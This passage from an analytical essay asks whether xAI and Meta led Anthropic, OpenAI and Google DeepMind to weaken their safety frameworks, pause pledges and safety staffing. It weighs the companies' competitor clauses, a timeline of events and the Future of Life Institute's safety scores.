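| Anthropic has a highly capable model and no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
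| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here roughly means able to speed up AI research dramatically. Because the second row says "all", Anthropic would no longer have to match the careful companies under that commitment if xAI had such a model and could not show that it was safe, even if OpenAI and Google DeepMind had excellent safeguards. This could plausibly happen, since xAI had published no data on whether its models could carry out AI research. Anthropic kept the appendix in the version that took effect in July 2026.

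Google DeepMind attached a similar condition to its framework in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted them too. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept the idea. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company argues that some measures protect society only if "all relevant organizations" match them. It may also consider how capable and well protected other companies' models are when it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable.

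Meta's change was more mixed. Its *Frontier AI Framework* had promised to stop developing a critical-risk model that Meta could not make safer. The corresponding sentence in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* promises only to implement the measures in a table, which may still include a halt. But Meta made the threshold stricter. Under the old "uniquely enable" test, Meta's model could have stayed below the threshold because a rival's model was equally dangerous. Now a model reaches the threshold if it contributes substantially to an attack. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous", which is accurate for the threshold.

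Weaker pledges could reduce spending on safety staff indirectly. Suppose that a month's delay costs a company $500 million and that 50 more safety specialists would cost $25 million a year. If the company has firmly promised to delay, hiring them pays for itself if it shortens the delay by a day and a half. Without the promise, the company can release on time whether or not it hires them, so the financial case for hiring largely disappears. Anthropic credited its earlier policy with creating this kind of pressure, which led the company to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons.

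So far, Anthropic does not seem to have reduced its safeguards. GovAI, an AI governance research group whose first reaction was rather negative, reported in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company was not lowering any existing safeguards. The risk is that when its models become more dangerous, Anthropic will do less than it otherwise would have.

### Which rivals the companies name

None of these frameworks identifies xAI or Meta as the reason for a weaker commitment.

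| Company | When it made commitments depend on others | How it describes the others | xAI or Meta named as a reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 for emergencies, more broadly since October 2024 | "competitors" | No |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "another frontier AI model developer" | No |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | "all relevant organizations" | No |
| Meta | February 2025, through its "uniquely enable" threshold | No particular group | No |

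The companies' public explanations are just as general. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An Anthropic employee who worked on the new policy wrote that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity, but declined to name them. xAI and Meta would fit that description, as would several Chinese companies.

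When the companies are more specific, they usually mention China or one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive all said in 2026 that they could support a pause or slowdown. No company offered to go first, and the Future of Life Institute noted that they wanted well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

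After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The leading companies also respond to one another. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022 because of ChatGPT, and Altman declared one at OpenAI three years later after Google released Gemini 3.

Nobody blames xAI or Meta, but that is only weak evidence that they had no influence. Companies rarely admit that a particular rival made them less careful, and since 2026 Anthropic has also depended on xAI's owner for computing power. But the companies' explanations don't support critics who say that xAI or Meta caused the change, either.

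### Release dates and hiring

Competition could also reduce safety work without changing a written policy, by leaving evaluators less time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on new models from months to days. The Decoder noted that such reports came out shortly before OpenAI published the framework with its competitor clause.

xAI and Meta probably contributed to this pressure. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Meta released Llama 4 in April. But DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 came out in the same few months, and Google was a far larger threat to OpenAI's business. If xAI and Meta had not existed, OpenAI would still have had strong reasons to hurry.

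Shorter tests don't necessarily mean fewer safety staff. A company might hire more evaluators to finish sooner, or automate their work. Its safety staff might also have no time for anything except the next launch, as Robinson complained when he left OpenAI, and alignment research would then suffer even if the headcount stayed the same.

Meta may have made safety researchers more expensive. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Most of these offers went to people who build models, but safety researchers have similar skills and can ask for more when their colleagues' pay rises. If the cost of a safety researcher doubled from $500,000 to $1 million, a company that kept its safety budget at $50 million could employ 50 instead of 100.

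Neither company appears to have taken many safety staff from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Meta's best-known safety hires came from Scale AI and Virtue AI, and xAI never had more than a handful of declared safety staff. The safety researchers who left OpenAI for another AI developer mostly went to Anthropic or to new companies, and a move from OpenAI's alignment team to Anthropic's doesn't change the industry's total number of safety staff.

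### Other reasons for the leaders' cuts

OpenAI's loss of safety staff is the best-documented decline at any leading lab, and it began in 2024 with internal disputes. Leike's complaint about "shiny products" suggests commercial pressure. But when he resigned that May, ChatGPT was already the most popular chatbot, and xAI had released its first model only six months earlier.

Anthropic also had reasons for changing its policy that did not depend on how careful its competitors were. It found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments or other companies to act. It also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone, such as a level of security that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, had described as "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. The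 Anthropic employee who worked on the revision thought the old rules had pushed staff towards unrealistic goals.

Anthropic's critics can fairly answer that a company with a lot of money at stake will find such reasons persuasive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that press reports blaming competitive pressure were oversimplified but not wrong. He also asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. If he is right to worry, the leaders can lower the baseline themselves. Meta published its weaker wording on stopping development about six weeks after Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, though Meta had probably started drafting it earlier.

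Other evidence shows no general retreat from safety by the leading companies. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team grew quickly until at least August 2024, and OpenAI's total safety staff has probably grown too. In April 2026 Google DeepMind raised one of its security standards to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis that judged the update an improvement overall. OpenAI slowed work on a dangerous model in August 2026, and Anthropic paused general releases in November, although neither could count on xAI or Meta to do the same.

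### How newcomers and careless rivals can raise standards

A new company does not have to lower the baseline. Anthropic was two years old when it published the first safety framework in September 2023, based on an idea METR had developed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within eight months. Anthropic called this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards.

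This example shows that new entrants can improve the leaders' practice, so their arrival does not inevitably lead to low minimum standards. But it also shows that frontier developers copy one another, and they may copy bad habits as well as good ones. Bad habits could even spread faster because they save money.

A company that neglects safety can also prompt its competitors to defend safety standards. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and safety researchers at rival companies objected publicly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless" and said that the other leading developers at least did something to assess safety and document the results. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August, the same month as its final framework. Criticism from competitors may have contributed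 to this, though xAI had also just signed the safety chapter of the EU's code.

Rivals have a commercial interest in such criticism. Williams and colleagues noted that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and talented staff. Anthropic gains more from looking careful when xAI looks worse. This gives the leading companies a reason to keep some visible safety work, although they may favour long system cards over research that customers never see.

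Companies with weak safety practices also strengthen the case for laws. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute observed that a few motivated companies were adopting stronger controls while others neglected basic safeguards, and blamed this partly on the lack of a common legal minimum. Three US states have since passed laws that cover every large developer. xAI's conduct was at most one of lawmakers' many reasons for acting.

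xAI and Meta also were not always on the same side. In 2024 Musk, xAI's owner, supported the broader California safety bill that Newsom vetoed, which would have set a higher legal minimum. Meta opposed it, as did two of the leaders, Google and OpenAI.

### Testing the claim against the dates

If xAI and Meta caused the leaders to cut back, the leaders' decisions should have followed an action by xAI or Meta more closely than they followed other events.

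| Date | xAI and Meta | The leaders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July to September 2023 | xAI launches and Meta releases Llama 2 | Anthropic publishes the first framework, with an exception for emergencies |
| November and December 2023 | xAI releases its first model and Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team | OpenAI publishes a framework with no competitor clause |
| May 2024 | Both sign the Seoul commitments | OpenAI dissolves Superalignment, and Google DeepMind publishes a framework with no competitor clause |
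| October 2024 | No major safety change | Anthropic broadens its exception, and OpenAI closes AGI Readiness |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes its framework and xAI a draft | Google DeepMind makes some measures depend on other companies |
| April 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4 | OpenAI adds its competitor clause |
| July 2025 | xAI declares four safety staff and releases Grok 4 | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticise xAI |
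| September 2025 | No major safety change | Google DeepMind removes its most explicit condition |
| February 2026 | SpaceX absorbs xAI | Anthropic drops its pause pledge |
| April 2026 | Meta replaces its framework | Google DeepMind raises a security standard |

Some of the dates count against the claim. Before xAI had released a model, Anthropic had already allowed for a rival "scaling in so reckless a manner" that it threatened a global catastrophe. Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote their competitor clauses before xAI disclosed how few safety staff it had. But Google DeepMind softened its condition two months after the release of Grok 4, when it could cite a recent example of a careless competitor.

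Other dates are consistent with the claim. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's first safety frameworks had no competitor clause, but both companies added one in early 2025, when xAI and Meta had become more serious rivals. By then DeepSeek had also become a more serious rival, and the leading companies were competing harder with one another, so the cause can't be identified from the timing alone.

If weak companies were pulling the leaders down, the leaders' safety scores should have moved towards the weak companies' scores. The table shows the Future of Life Institute's scores out of 4.3, with a simple average for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

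| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the three leaders | 2.17 | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

The leaders scored slightly better in July 2026 than a year earlier, while xAI's score almost halved, widening the gap between them from 0.94 to 1.67 points. Part of the leaders' gain came from Google DeepMind starting to answer the survey. The scores don't measure staffing, and a year may be too short for bad practices to spread. The small drop in the leaders' scores after December 2025 could be the start of a decline, since all three are among the four companies that weakened their pause pledges.

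Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* interpreted the weakened pledges as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. That is a reasonable reading, but companies that face the same temptation can all weaken their promises without xAI or Meta having started the trend.

Better evidence could change this judgement. Yearly counts of safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all using the same definition, would show whether their safety investment fell. If it did, a hiring plan or launch memo that cited Grok or Llama as a reason to spend less on safety would connect the cut to xAI or Meta. OpenAI has promised to announce any reduction in safeguards it makes in response to a rival, so it could also supply evidence.
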